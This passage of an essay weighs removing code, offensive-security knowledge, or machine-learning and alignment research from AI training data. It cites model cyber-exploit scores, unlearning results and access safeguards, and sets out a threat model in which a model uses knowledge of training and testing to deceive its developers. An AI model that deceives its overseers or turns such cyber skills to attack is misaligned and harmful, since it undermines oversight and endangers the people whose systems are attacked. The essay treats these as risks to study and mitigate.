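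Data analysis would suffer more. A program of a few lines can average 200,000 rows, but a model can't do that reliably by reading them. People could supply ready-made tools for averages, charts and standard statistical tests, and a calculator would let the model check its arithmetic. But ready-made tools can't cover needs that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a task in which Opus 5 had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it couldn't view directly, so it wrote its own image-analysis program to extract the shapes from the raw pixels. No competing model managed the task in five attempts.

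The model would also lose the ability to write computer-checked proofs, because these are written in a programming language that a proof checker can read. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A model that can't program could still write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, but people or another model would have to check them. This is also a loss for safety, since a proof checker lets people rely on a result without trusting the model that produced it.

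Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that one tester used the model to complete a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, which would have taken a team of engineers weeks. A company chooses which successes to advertise, so this is not a typical case. Still, an AI developer whose best model couldn't do such work would lose many of its customers to competitors.

Advocates of withholding code can reply that a developer could sell a coding model under strict controls and a separate model without coding for teaching, legal advice or planning. The model without coding would work best where people read its answers and act on them. It would work less well as an office agent, which often needs to write a short script to finish a task. The split would also fail in its purpose if the developer worries most about its most capable model but reserves that model for software,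 where customers will pay the most for it.

### Removing only the ability to hack

Kyle O'Brien, lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, has said he is particularly interested in filtering out offensive security knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering. Many plans for controlling an untrusted model depend on computer security, so a model that knows less about attacks should be easier to control. He thinks the filtering may be difficult, but he had thought the same about biology.

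*On excluding dangerous information from training* lists what such a filter should remove, including records of specific vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them, the defences that operating systems use against those techniques, and hacking tools. The essay argues that this material is easy to detect and largely separate from everything else, so few legitimate users would miss it. Those who need it, such as professional security testers, could train narrower models.

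One reader objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code, which users in a hurry would put online anyway. The reader pointed out that a model with no training on code would avoid this problem. The essay's author replied that programmers need to know about common mistakes and how to avoid them, but not how attackers exploit them, and that the filter could leave in what programmers need. Compilers and operating systems apply many of the defences automatically, so most programmers never have to think about them.

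The reply is persuasive about exploitation but less so about finding flaws. A vulnerability is often an ordinary bug, so a model that is good at debugging will also find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) similarly says that the abilities a security team uses to find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it.

Unlearning experiments suggest that security facts can be separated fairly well from other computing knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a method that greatly reduced correct answers to questions about offensive security, with minimal effect on general knowledge and harmless computing questions. *AGT^AO* (2026) reports that its method also lowered the score for hazardous security knowledge, while the college computer science score rose from 50.0 to 51.0, or one more correct answer in a hundred.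 Another method reduced the computer science score to 15.0, below the 25 or so expected from guessing, so that model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

These tests measure what a model knows about attacks, not whether it can carry one out. They also depend on which knowledge the experimenters count as dangerous. *AGT^AO* treats a question about fuzzers (programs that feed unusual inputs to software until it fails) as ordinary computer science that the model should still answer, while *On excluding dangerous information from training* would filter information about fuzzers out of the training data. Removing selected programs from a model's memory is harder still, and *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) found that existing methods often damage code generation in general.

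The best evidence about skill comes from Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks, as it had with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The company says Opus 5 still became much better at them because it had become more capable in general. The Opus 5 *System Card* (2026) gives the scores below, which Anthropic measured with the model's safeguards switched off. Mythos 5 is the company's stronger security model, with restricted access.

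| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is far behind at exploiting them. The distinction matters because, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that what worried them most about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. But the comparison with Opus 4.8 is less reassuring. The number of working Firefox exploits rose sixfold from that general model to Opus 5, without deliberate cyber training. That increase of 109 exploits is larger than the remaining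 gap of 90 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller gap when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated attacks against whole networks. It judged the model about as capable as Mythos 5. In one simulation of a company network, Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts. These attacks require a model to carry out many steps in sequence and recover from mistakes, skills it can practise in almost any kind of agent work. The simulated networks had known weaknesses and no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to poorly protected companies.

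Later models have continued the trend. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, then matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. If Anthropic again avoided cyber training, general progress was enough to close the gap.

These results don't show that every competent coding model can hack. Anthropic also attributes the cyber skill of Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, to its general capabilities, but it completed only 3.3% of the multi-stage attacks. The results also don't show what a filter could achieve, because avoiding cyber tasks in training doesn't remove security writing from the pretraining data, and Opus 5 could have learned about attacks from the web. A filtered model might find just as many flaws but have more trouble exploiting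 them, since exploitation depends more on specialised techniques. Outsiders also can't verify what Anthropic left out of training.

ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing hacking ability while training Opus 4.7. The company described the model's cyber capabilities as less advanced than those of Mythos, but we can't tell whether the experiment worked without comparing Opus 4.7 to a version trained in the usual way.

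For its newer models, the company relies heavily on controlling access. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it. Opus 5 will look for flaws in source code, but its safeguards block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Approved security professionals can get access with fewer restrictions. This keeps the model useful for defence, but anyone who steals the parameters or gets past the safeguards can still use the ability. Filtering would offer some protection even then. Suppression during pretraining might offer more, although Glarou and Jaggi tested it only on medical knowledge.

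### Removing only AI research

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes removing a different set of texts: machine-learning papers and the main forums on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The author argues that to deceive its developers, a model needs to know that it is in training, how training works and how people will test it. The author guesses that removing these sources would catch about 80% of the relevant text, with almost no loss of general ability.

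The essay considers several objections. Models might need this material to help with alignment research, but developers could teach it later to models that had passed safety tests. A very capable model might infer what was missing, though the author doubts that this would make the filter useless. Removing good papers might also weaken reasoning, as some people fear removing code would, but the author would accept that. The code experiments don't show whether this would happen, because papers mostly contain prose and mathematics, but alignment forums are such a small part of the training data that removing them should have little effect.

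A bigger problem is that the filter would not remove GitHub's machine-learning programs from the training data. A script that trains a neural network specifies its layers, its loss and how training adjusts its parameters, often with comments that explain why. A model could learn a lot about AI research from thousands of such scripts. One reader suggested a much narrower filter that would use a language model to find text about how people test AI systems for deception. Such text would be easier to separate from ordinary programming, but removing it would do little to stop a model from improving other models.

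Withholding code instead of AI research papers might produce a model that understands the research well but can't carry out the experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. A model that can't program would fail at the competition but might do well on the arguments. It could also propose experiments for people or coding models to run, so withholding code would stop it from doing AI research alone but not from speeding up the research of others.
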